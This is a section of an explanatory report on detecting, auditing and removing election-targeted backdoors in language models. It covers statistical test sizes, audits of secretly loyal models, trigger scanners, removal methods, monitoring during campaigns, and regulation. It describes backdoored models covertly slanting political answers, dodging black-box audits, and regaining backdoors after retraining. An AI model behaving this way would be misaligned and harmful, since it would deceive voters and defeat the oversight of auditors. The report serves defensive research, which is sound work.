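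Testers are much more likely to find a backdoor if they deliberately vary the conditions that might trigger it. For example, a company could vary the stated date over 24 months and the stated location over 50 regions, and send 20 prompts for each combination. That takes 24 × 50 × 20 = 24,000 prompts, which a large company could easily automate. If the trigger was one of those months, regions or combinations, the test would include it, and a payload such as a false voting deadline would be easy to notice.

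Detecting political slant takes many more answers. Suppose 50% of a model's normal answers about candidate B are favourable, and the trigger raises the share to 55%. The tester compares a group of answers with the trigger and an equally large group without it. A standard formula gives the number of answers needed in each group:

*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

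Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares and *p̄* is their average. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% of tests with no real shift (5% significance), and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real shift (80% power). For shares of 50% and 55%, the result is about 1,565 answers per group. The number rises steeply as the shift gets smaller.

| Favourable answers without the trigger | Favourable answers with the trigger | Answers needed in each group |
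|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 93 |
| 50% | 60% | 388 |
| 50% | 55% | 1,565 |
| 50% | 52% | 9,806 |

Grading errors increase the number of answers needed to detect a shift. If the grader mislabels one answer in ten at random, a shift from 50% to 55% looks like one from 50% to 54%, and each group needs about 2,450 answers.

The 24,000-prompt test has only 20 answers for each combination of month and region. With a five-point slant, the tester would expect 11 favourable answers out of 20 instead of 10, a difference that is impossible to distinguish from chance. Collecting 1,565 answers for each of the 1,200 combinations would require nearly 1.9 million answers, and the 5% threshold would still flag about 60 harmless combinations.

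A trigger that depends only on the month is easier to find, because the tester can combine all 50 regions. This gives 1,000 answers for each month to compare with the 23,000 from other months. If the backdoor is active in only one month, the test has about an 87% chance of flagging it. Checking 24 months will also produce about one false alarm. A threshold strict enough to prevent that would cut the chance of detection to about 50%, so it makes more sense to keep the looser threshold and collect new answers for any month that looks suspicious.

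A few questions can reveal a large slant. The model that Yan and colleagues trained to be negative about Biden gave negative answers 44.5% of the time, compared with 0% for the normal model, so 20 questions would have produced about nine negative answers. Small slants are harder to detect, and so are slants that appear only under conditions the tester didn't think to vary, such as the length of the conversation.

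### An audit of models with a known loyalty

Audits can go further than standard tests by trying to draw out a model's hidden behavior. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, from May 2026, measured how well this works on Lamerton and Roger's three loyal Qwen-2.5 models, described earlier. Those models encouraged extreme acts on one politician's behalf in about 70% of conversations where a user revealed suitable extreme views.

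The researchers audited the models from the position of outsiders with different amounts of information. At the lowest level, the auditor knew only that models can have hidden objectives. At the next level, the auditor also knew that secret loyalties exist. The auditor was then also given either the activation condition or the politician, and at the highest level, both.

Auditors tested the models with five fixed black-box techniques, including asking the model directly and writing the beginning of its reply for it. Each technique used ten prompts, and each model answered each prompt three times. None of the techniques detected any model's loyalty to a politician unless the auditor already knew which politician it was. Knowing only the activation condition didn't help. With the politician known, the best combination of model and technique revealed the loyalty in five of 30 answers (17%),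 and many combinations revealed it in none.

Petri, an AI agent that audits a model by inventing scenarios and holding whole conversations with it, did little better. Its scores for the loyal models were close to those for unmodified ones until it was given both the politician and the condition. Human readers of the transcripts then found the loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of the conversations. But they also found loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations with the smallest unmodified model, because Petri's prompts were extreme enough to produce them in a model with no loyalty. An auditor therefore needs to compare the results with those for a clean model or for other politicians. When Lamerton and Roger repeated the five fixed techniques using both facts, the medium-sized model showed the loyal behaviour in 18% of answers for the real politician and in 4% to 8% for four others.

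Election testers have the advantage of already knowing the candidates, but they would still have to search for the condition that triggers the backdoor. Testing two candidates under each of the 1,200 combinations of month and region, with 20 conversations per case, would take 48,000 full conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider a brute-force search over even a moderately broad set of possibilities too expensive, and recommend starting with the most likely principals and conditions.

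These detection rates don't transfer directly to an election-targeted backdoor. A persuasive but reasonable-sounding answer is harder to recognize than incitement. On the other hand, the activation condition was a user with extreme views, which is rarer in ordinary tests than a question about a candidate. The samples were also small. Finding nothing in 30 answers is compatible with a true rate of about 10%.

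### Screening the training data

Lamerton and Roger had more success with the training data than with the finished models. They mixed the poisoned conversations with ordinary ones in three proportions, drew 100 at random from each mixture, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning each one was, from 1 to 5.

| Share of the data that was poisoned | Conversations with the top rating | Of those, actually poisoned |
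|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

The samples would have contained about 12, six and three poisoned conversations on average. Probably fewer than half of them received the top rating, but one flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation. The fixed black-box techniques detected the loyalty in at most one answer in 30 when applied to models trained on the same mixtures.

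Sampling works less well when poisoned examples are rarer. Yan and colleagues needed only 52 slanted examples among 52,000 to make about 40% of a model's answers about Biden negative. A random sample of 100 of the 52,000 would have about a 90% chance of containing none of them. A company could have a model read all 52,000, but having it read a pretraining dataset of trillions of words would cost far more.

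The screening model must also be able to recognize poisoned examples. A conversation that encourages terrorism is obviously concerning, but a friendly paragraph about candidate B looks like ordinary political writing. The pattern is visible only across many examples, so a company worried about elections should compare how the whole dataset treats each candidate, as well as rating each example. Lamerton and Roger caution that other kinds of poisoned data might pass such screening entirely.

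### Microsoft's scanner

A white-box audit can use the model's parameters and internal activity, so the company or anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can carry one out. In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (February 2026), Microsoft researchers Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues published a scanner that tries to recover the trigger from the model. The scanner relies on the observation that backdoored models tend to memorize their poisoned training examples.

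The scanner first prompts the model in a way that makes it repeat pieces of its training data, using 510 different settings to get varied output. It then looks for strings of text that keep recurring. Next it puts each candidate string in front of ordinary prompts and looks for three signs of a trigger:

- the model processes the string almost separately from the rest of the prompt;
- the model becomes unusually certain about what to write next;
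- its output differs sharply from what it would write without the string.

Finally, the scanner takes the ten strongest candidates and checks whether any of them makes the model behave differently.

In tests, the scanner caught 36 of 41 models whose payload was a fixed hostile phrase. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but 13 is too few to rule out a false-positive rate as high as 20%. In the five models it missed, the scanner either failed to extract the trigger from the recovered text or ranked other strings above it.

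Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested six models that wrote insecure code when a phrase in the prompt stated a particular year, and the scanner detected five. This result is more relevant to elections because the trigger was a date and the payload varied with the request. But the scanner could measure the payload with software that finds security flaws, and it flagged a model only if a candidate trigger at least doubled the rate of vulnerable code. Political slant would need its own measure, which the researchers say others could add, but detecting a slant of a few percentage points would require far more answers than they used for each candidate trigger.

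The scanner largely assumes a short, fixed trigger, though it doesn't require a fixed output. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't test triggers that vary or depend on context. A date that always appears in the same place in the system prompt might fit the assumption, but a topic that voters raise in many different ways, or a conversation's ninth reply, would not. Some rival methods make stronger assumptions. BAIT tries to reconstruct the payload and works only if it is fixed, while ICLScan needs the tester to know the payload already.

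### Hidden objectives, probes and self-reports

Other white-box methods, such as *sparse autoencoders*, don't look for a particular string of text. Sparse autoencoders break a model's internal activity into many simpler components, which people can try to interpret. In an *auditing game* run by Marks and colleagues (2025), one team trained a model with a hidden objective and other teams, with different kinds of access, tried to discover it. According to the summary in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, direct questioning never succeeded under realistic conditions, but auditors could recover the objective with sparse autoencoders.

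This approach is attractive for finding political slant because it does not require a short trigger or a fixed output. However, the hidden objective in the game was general, with no principal and no narrow condition. Components related to a date-triggered payload might stay inactive throughout an audit in spring. Auditors might still notice a component that connects a candidate with a time of year, but nobody has tested this on an election-targeted backdoor.

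A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity while it processes a prompt. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) found that simple probes could accurately predict when a model from the "Sleeper Agents" line of work was about to misbehave. Probes don't depend on the exact wording of the answer, so they could in principle detect a payload that varies. But Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that probes need prompts that activate the backdoor, which defenders rarely have. Without such a prompt, the activity a probe would detect doesn't occur, so before release probes have the same coverage problem as black-box tests. They may be more useful for monitoring voters' real conversations.

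It is also unclear what a probe would detect in a model with a political payload. Insecure code and hostile phrases differ sharply from a model's normal output, but a normal model mentions candidate B's clinics before their cost half the time. A backdoored model's internal activity might look much the same when it does this.

Developers can also try to train a model to report its own trigger. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) found that models could sometimes recognize that they had a backdoor even when the trigger was absent. The models usually could not say what the trigger was, although further training designed for that purpose helped. A tester can easily check a reported trigger by putting it into a set of prompts and measuring the answers. This works best for a trigger that can be described in a few words, whether it is a topic, a period or an exact phrase.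 A model's denial is much weaker evidence, as the failure of direct questioning in the two audits above suggests.

### Removing a backdoor without knowing the trigger

If an audit raises suspicion but doesn't find the trigger, the company can still try to remove any backdoor. Antipov (November 2026) described three new methods in *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* ("Your AI may be booby-trapped"), an article on the Russian site SecurityLab. One edits the small sets of extra weights that developers often add when they fine-tune a model. Another directs any backdoor into a separate part of the model during training, which the developer can switch off before release. In most tests, the activation rate fell from about 100% to 10% or less.

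*Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* (Li and Kim, 2026) describes the third method, which requires neither knowing the trigger nor having a clean copy of the model. It therefore suits a company that suspects one of its own engineers or a firm that has downloaded a model from a stranger.

Li and Kim first investigated where backdoors are stored. Language models alternate between attention components and components called MLPs, which process the information at each position in the text. The backdoor still worked when the researchers undid the poisoned changes to the attention components, but disappeared when they undid the changes to the MLPs. The MLPs stored it redundantly, so it survived unless the researchers undid the changes in at least 12 consecutive blocks of the model.

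In one removal method, the defender makes several copies of the suspicious model and trains a different, known backdoor into each. For each copy, the defender also trains a matching one on the same ordinary examples without the backdoor. Subtracting one from the other shows which parts of the model change when it learns a backdoor. Parts that change strongly and consistently across six pairs probably help to connect triggers with payloads in general. The defender resets those parts in the suspicious model, then fine-tunes it on about 200 clean examples to repair the damage.

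In tests that altered the full model, this cut the average activation rate for "sentiment steering" from 28% to 2% in a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters and from 52% to 3% in one with 13 billion. A payload that made the model refuse requests was more stubborn. It fell from 82% to 7% in the smaller model but only from 85% to 26% in the larger one. The smaller model's average score on eight standard tests was 63.5% after treatment for one of the backdoors, compared with 62.8% before it and 66.3% for a model that had never had a backdoor.

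In the benchmark these studies use, the "sentiment steering" payload is apparently a fixed insult rather than a political slant, so the result is weak evidence that the method would remove a tendency to describe candidate B warmly. Slant may also rely on parts of the model that it uses for all political writing, and resetting those could damage its answers about every candidate.

### Removing a backdoor once the trigger is known

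Removing a backdoor is much easier when the trigger is known. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) compare a model's average internal activity on prompts with and without the trigger. The difference gives a direction in the model's internal space that represents the backdoor. Their method, NEEDLE, edits the weights so the model can no longer write information along that direction.

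This direction overlaps with those a model uses to refuse harmful requests. Simply deleting it from one model raised the rate of harmful answers by 14 percentage points. NEEDLE therefore protects four refusal-related directions while it edits, which reduced the increase to about six points.

Kim and colleagues compared NEEDLE with other methods, including CROW, the smoothing method discussed earlier, on six backdoors in each of two 4-billion-parameter models. The table gives the average share of triggered prompts that still produced the payload and the average change in general ability.

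| Method | Must the defender know the trigger? | Payload remaining, Gemma 3 | Payload remaining, Qwen3 | Change in ability, Gemma 3 | Change in ability, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.5% | 99.1% | – | – |
| Fine-tuning on clean examples | No | 69.3% | 65.4% | +0.8% | +2.0% |
| Fine-tuning on normal answers to triggered prompts | Yes | 29.4% | 29.6% | +0.7% | +1.9% |
| CROW | No | 5.0% | 63.3% | −14.8% | −4.5% |
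| Li and Kim's method | No | 37.6% | 27.8% | +1.6% | +3.9% |
| NEEDLE | Yes | 1.7% | 5.0% | −0.5% | −0.7% |

Li and Kim's method did much worse in this paper's tests than in their own. The two papers used different models and backdoors, and researchers often get worse results from a rival's method than its inventors did, so its true performance may be somewhere between the two results. Results also varied greatly between backdoors, so a defender can't assume that either paper's average applies to an unknown one.

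NEEDLE's advantage depends on first finding the trigger, perhaps with a scanner like Microsoft's. The payloads were again an insult, a refusal and inserted code. With a topic trigger, the direction that separates triggered from untriggered prompts would include the topic itself, so deleting it might also remove some of what the model knows about the candidate. Kim and colleagues didn't test this.

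A defender with a trusted copy of the original model can also measure how far a fine-tuned version has drifted from it, without knowing the trigger. *LoRA-Patch* (2026) does this by comparing the directions associated with refusal in the two models. Five backdoored versions of a Llama model had drifted much further than a harmlessly fine-tuned version. One of the five used Virtual Prompt Injection, the method that worked best for political slant in Das and colleagues' experiments. It is not yet known whether a purely political payload, which does not involve refusal, would cause the same drift.

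### Does the backdoor stay away?

A backdoor that no longer activates may still have left traces in the weights. In *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, Fu and Gao (2026) studied methods that remove backdoors by editing a fine-tuned model's extra weights. Such an edit reduced the activation rate from 60.4% to zero in seconds. The researchers then trained the cleaned model on five poisoned examples. After one pass through those examples, the activation rate was back to between 92% and 100% for most of the methods they tried, including NEEDLE and LoRA-Patch. After two passes, it was 100% for all the existing methods.

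The leftover traces shortened the attack by only one pass, since a model that had never had the backdoor also reached 100% after two. Anyone who can train a cleaned model on poisoned examples could install a new backdoor almost as easily. Fu and Gao's own method prevented the backdoor's return after one pass and limited it to 43% after two in their larger test, but the method was designed for the situation being tested.

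For a company, the greater worry is a backdoor that returns during harmless training. This happened in the replication of "Sleeper Agents" described earlier, when the models that talked like pirates were trained to speak normally again. A company that removes a backdoor should therefore repeat its triggered tests after every later update, because the first results apply only to the weights it tested.

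Imperfect removal can still protect an election. In the high case calculated from sourced figures, the backdoor caused about 32,000 voters to switch from A to B, assuming every relevant conversation received a triggered answer. If removal cut the activation rate to 5%, about 1,600 voters would switch. At 28%, roughly the rate Li and Kim's method left in Qwen3, about 9,000 would. Either number could still decide a very close race.

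Replacing the model is often safer than repairing it. If the company in the running example discovered the backdoor in May, it could return to a copy saved before February, discard the engineer's examples and repeat the later training. That would take time and computing power, but the company wouldn't have to trust a removal method that nobody has tested on political slant. A news website that had downloaded the model would have no such copy unless the company had released an earlier one. The website also couldn't count on removing the backdoor by fine-tuning the model on its own articles. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, by Luong and Chen, explains that LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that small firms often use because it needs less computing power, makes changes too weak and too poorly aimed to reliably overwrite a backdoor in the original weights.

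## Who could notice and stop it during a campaign?

Outside researchers could notice a large slant within days if they were already asking the chatbot the same political questions every day. A small slant, or one that started in the last week of the campaign, could easily last until the vote. Several groups monitored chatbots before the 2026 US midterms, but most looked for factual errors. Only the company that runs a closed model can inspect its weights or withdraw it.

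### What hides a slant, and what exposes it

Voters see only their own conversations, and even a normal chatbot gives different people different answers. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, asked consumer chatbots to score the effects of presidential actions from −5 to +5, then immediately repeated the identical request. The two scores differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points on average, and Google's Gemini Flash switched between a positive and a negative score almost 4% of the time. Vasilyev also cites an audit of chatbots' answers about the war in Ukraine, in which asking again in a new chat changed the answer's accuracy for up to 53% of the prompts.

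A voter who notices something odd will probably assume that the chatbot has made a mistake, because chatbots make so many. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that in an October sample from seven AI platforms, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated and 5.9% could have misled a voter. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) describes a case in which Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones. Nothing suggests that anyone intended this, but a false deadline produced by a backdoor would look much the same.

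The more voters use the chatbot, the more likely someone is to notice the backdoor. If 704,000 voters discuss the election with it, as in the earlier estimate, and one in 10,000 posts a suspicious answer online, reporters would have about 70 examples to compare and test. Users exposed changes to Grok's prompt in roughly this way in 2025. An employee might also leak the training data or an internal message about the plan.

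Researchers can use saved transcripts to compare a new model with an older one that the company has withdrawn. Timoneda's comparison of Grok 3 with Grok 4.3 relied on 250 conversations about abortion saved in February 2026.

A difference between two releases is weak evidence of tampering. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) scores models on how consistently they treat opposing political requests. OpenAI's scores fell from 64.7% for GPT-5 to 43.0% for GPT-5.2, then rose to 57.2% for GPT-5.5, and nothing suggests that anyone tampered with these models.

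### Which checks would catch what?

| Check | What it could catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated outside sampling from many places and dates | A change in the answers that voters receive | Small slants, and conditions the samplers don't reproduce |
| Comparison with a frozen reference model | A changed model or prompt, or a difference that depends on the date | A backdoor in both copies, unless testers vary the trigger |
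| Published system prompts | A slanted instruction, if the published text is complete | Anything in the weights |
| Logs of changes | Who changed the prompt or the model, and when | Changes by people who can alter the logs |
| Cryptographic check of the weights | A model that someone swapped or edited after testing | A backdoor that was there during testing |
| Protected whistleblowing | A plan that several employees know about, and its purpose | A lone insider, or an outsider who poisoned web pages |

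A *frozen reference model* is an unchanged copy of the model that the company tested. If the public chatbot and the frozen copy give clearly different answers to the same questions, someone has probably changed the weights, the prompt or the tools. But if the backdoor was already in the weights, both will favour candidate B when given an October date, so the company should also test the frozen copy with a spring date. With web search turned off and everything else the same, a consistent difference between its spring and October answers must come from the date.

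The hash comparison described earlier can show that the company is running the weights it tested, but not that those weights were clean. In the running example, the engineer adds the backdoor in February and the company tests the model in May, so the hashes would match every day until the vote. The comparison also doesn't cover the system prompt, which needs its own hash.

If the company calculates both hashes itself, outsiders have to trust it. Some hardware can produce a signed record of what a machine has loaded, which is called *remote attestation*. An auditor could compare that record with a hash recorded during testing. The check would have to cover every version that users receive. Vasilyev found that on six days, Claude Sonnet 5 reported a different knowledge cutoff and wrote longer comments. This suggests that Anthropic was running a different model or configuration under the same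 name.

An employee can reveal things that testing the model's answers can't, such as who asked for the slant and why. Legal protection makes it safer to come forward, but to get the model corrected before the vote, the employee also needs to reach someone outside the group responsible for the slant who can investigate within days.

### Who was watching in 2025 and 2026?

The States United Democracy Center tested ChatGPT and Google's AI search answers in two rounds, collecting 497 answers in September and October 2025 and 402 in January and February 2026. In the first round, 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's contained factual errors, compared with none from either in the second round.

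Around 2 February, in the middle of the second round, Google began replacing its written answers to election questions with lists of links. The researchers' spot checks suggested that questions on other subjects still got written answers on the same days. The change was much easier to notice than a shift in tone would have been, because answers shrank from an average of 225 words to nine.

Gardner's organization, Innovating for the Public Good, ran a much larger project, which had collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races by late October. Its researchers took their questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions, so the wording matched what people search for. They found that the platforms refused or failed to answer 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. Gardner doesn't state in the announcement how often the researchers repeated each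 question.

Journalists ran smaller checks. According to Bot Mutiny, McQue's report for NPR included a test of five chatbots, four of which listed candidates to vote for. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed some of the report's findings. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides that found basic errors at rates of up to 48%. These checks could have exposed false voting information, but probably not an unusually warm description of candidate B.

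Vasilyev's study came closest to the kind of monitoring that could reveal a political backdoor. From 13 September to 12 October 2026, five chatbot set-ups from three companies judged 40 presidential actions and 15 hypothetical reforms twice a day. Vasilyev used the companies' own chat interfaces, so the models received whatever the companies normally supply.

The study found three changes in the services that affected political judgments, including the one in Sonnet 5. Another came when Mistral moved users to a new interface, after which its chatbot gave milder scores with less confidence for the rest of the month. The third affected Claude Opus 5, which became markedly more neutral on five days between 15 and 21 September. In one of its two settings, the share of zero scores rose to 14%, from 2.5% or less on other days.

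The change in Opus 5 was visible only in its judgments. Its comments were as long as usual, it reported the same knowledge cutoff, and Anthropic's published system prompt didn't change during the study. The episode ended the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5, and Vasilyev doesn't know what caused it. Outside monitoring can therefore detect a brief political shift without being able to explain it.

Someone who sampled once a week would have missed this episode if their sampling day fell on either of two weekdays. On any of the other five, they would have caught one unusual day, which is easy to dismiss as noise. Weekly sampling is better suited to slow changes. Vasilyev cites a 36-week study by Nogueira and colleagues that found a small drift to the right in ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, often when a company released a new model.

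Cen, Ilyas and colleagues monitored models on a larger scale around the 2024 presidential election. For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models* (2025), they put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost every day from late July to 12 November. They spent about $33,500 and used another $11,300 in credits from OpenAI and Google, which a university or a large newspaper could afford.

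Cen and colleagues separated questions whose answers should stay the same from questions whose answers should change with the news. A sudden shift in answers to the first kind suggests that the company changed something. The researchers found several abrupt shifts, some without a known explanation.

However, the researchers queried the models through APIs with their own system prompt, partly because chatbots limited the number of questions at the time. If a company supplied the date only in its own app, a date trigger would not have reached the models in a study like this.

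### Five weeks in the running example

Suppose a date trigger activates 35 days before the vote and raises the share of favourable answers about candidate B from 50% to 60%. An outside group collects 400 answers in each round and has at least 400 from before the trigger activated. By the formula used earlier, each round has about an 80% chance of detecting the shift.

The group waits for a second round to confirm the result, because a 5% false-alarm rate would produce one or two false alarms in 35 daily rounds. The company then takes a week to check the finding and return to an earlier model. The table assumes that both rounds detect the shift and that the trigger activates just after a weekly round, the worst timing for the group.

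| Event | Days before the vote, weekly sampling | Days before the vote, daily sampling |
|---|---|---|
| First triggered answer | 35 | 35 |
| First suspicion | 28 | 34 |
| Confirmation | 21 | 33 |
| Correction | 14 | 26 |
| Vote | 0 | 0 |

Voters would receive slanted answers for 21 days with weekly sampling and for nine with daily sampling. In the high case calculated from sourced figures, the backdoor made about 32,000 voters switch from A to B. If these conversations were spread evenly over the five weeks, about 19,000 voters would switch with weekly sampling and 8,000 with daily sampling. More people probably ask in the final weeks, which would make correction at either point more valuable, but people who had already voted by post couldn't change their votes.

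After a missed round, the weekly group waits seven days for the next one and the daily group waits one. But daily sampling in this example requires seven times as many answers. If the daily group could collect only 400 answers a week, it would get about 57 a day and would need roughly a week to detect the same shift. Spreading a small sample over more days helps mainly when the payload is obvious. If most triggered answers gave a false voting deadline, 57 answers would be enough to reveal it on the first day.

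The company's response is the slowest step in the daily timeline. The company may struggle to tell whether news, an ordinary update or an attack caused the shift. It could act before it knows, by returning to an earlier model or replacing election answers with links to official sites. Google's change in February shows a company can do the latter while answering other questions normally. If the trigger activated only five days before the vote, daily sampling would confirm the shift with three days left, too late for a week-long investigation. A company therefore needs to prepare a temporary replacement before the campaign starts.

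### What do current rules require?

The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies if the techniques impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The Act's bans took effect in February 2025, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. A backdoor that secretly influences voters seems to fit, but a regulator would have to prove the distortion and the harm, which would be difficult for a slant of a few percentage points.

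Companies that make general-purpose models have separate duties, and those with the most advanced models must assess and reduce large-scale risks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* includes harmful manipulation among these risks. A voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply, and the Commission says that most of the relevant companies have signed it. The signatories include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

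The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, get access to models to evaluate them and order corrections, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities share responsibility for enforcing the Act as a whole.

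A backdoor would count as harmful manipulation because of its effect, but the Commission's list of risks doesn't specifically mention behaviour that depends on a hidden condition. A company could assess its model's ordinary answers without ever supplying the trigger. Of the current rules, those that give the AI Office access to models are the most useful for finding a backdoor, because the office could test a model with election dates.

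Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States relies on self-regulation at the federal level. An executive order from June 2026 calls for protecting information systems from external threats and American technology from theft, according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026). Those aims don't address a company's own employees. The administration also has a framework for reviewing advanced models, but had not published it by September, when Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) called for its release. Outsiders therefore couldn't check whether the framework covered backdoors.

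State laws come closer to some of the checks described above, but they have other purposes. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and the state's attorney general enforces it. It also protects some safety staff who report catastrophic risks or violations of the act. It defines catastrophic risk in terms of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, so a chatbot that favoured candidate B would probably not qualify. Many states also restrict deceptive AI-made images and recordings of candidates, but those laws aren't aimed at slanted answers from a chatbot.

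On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The companies have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that they also promised minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

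None of these commitments requires anyone to look for hidden triggers or to give auditors the model's weights and training records. An auditor who sees only the model's ordinary answers could miss a trigger, just as the tests before release could.
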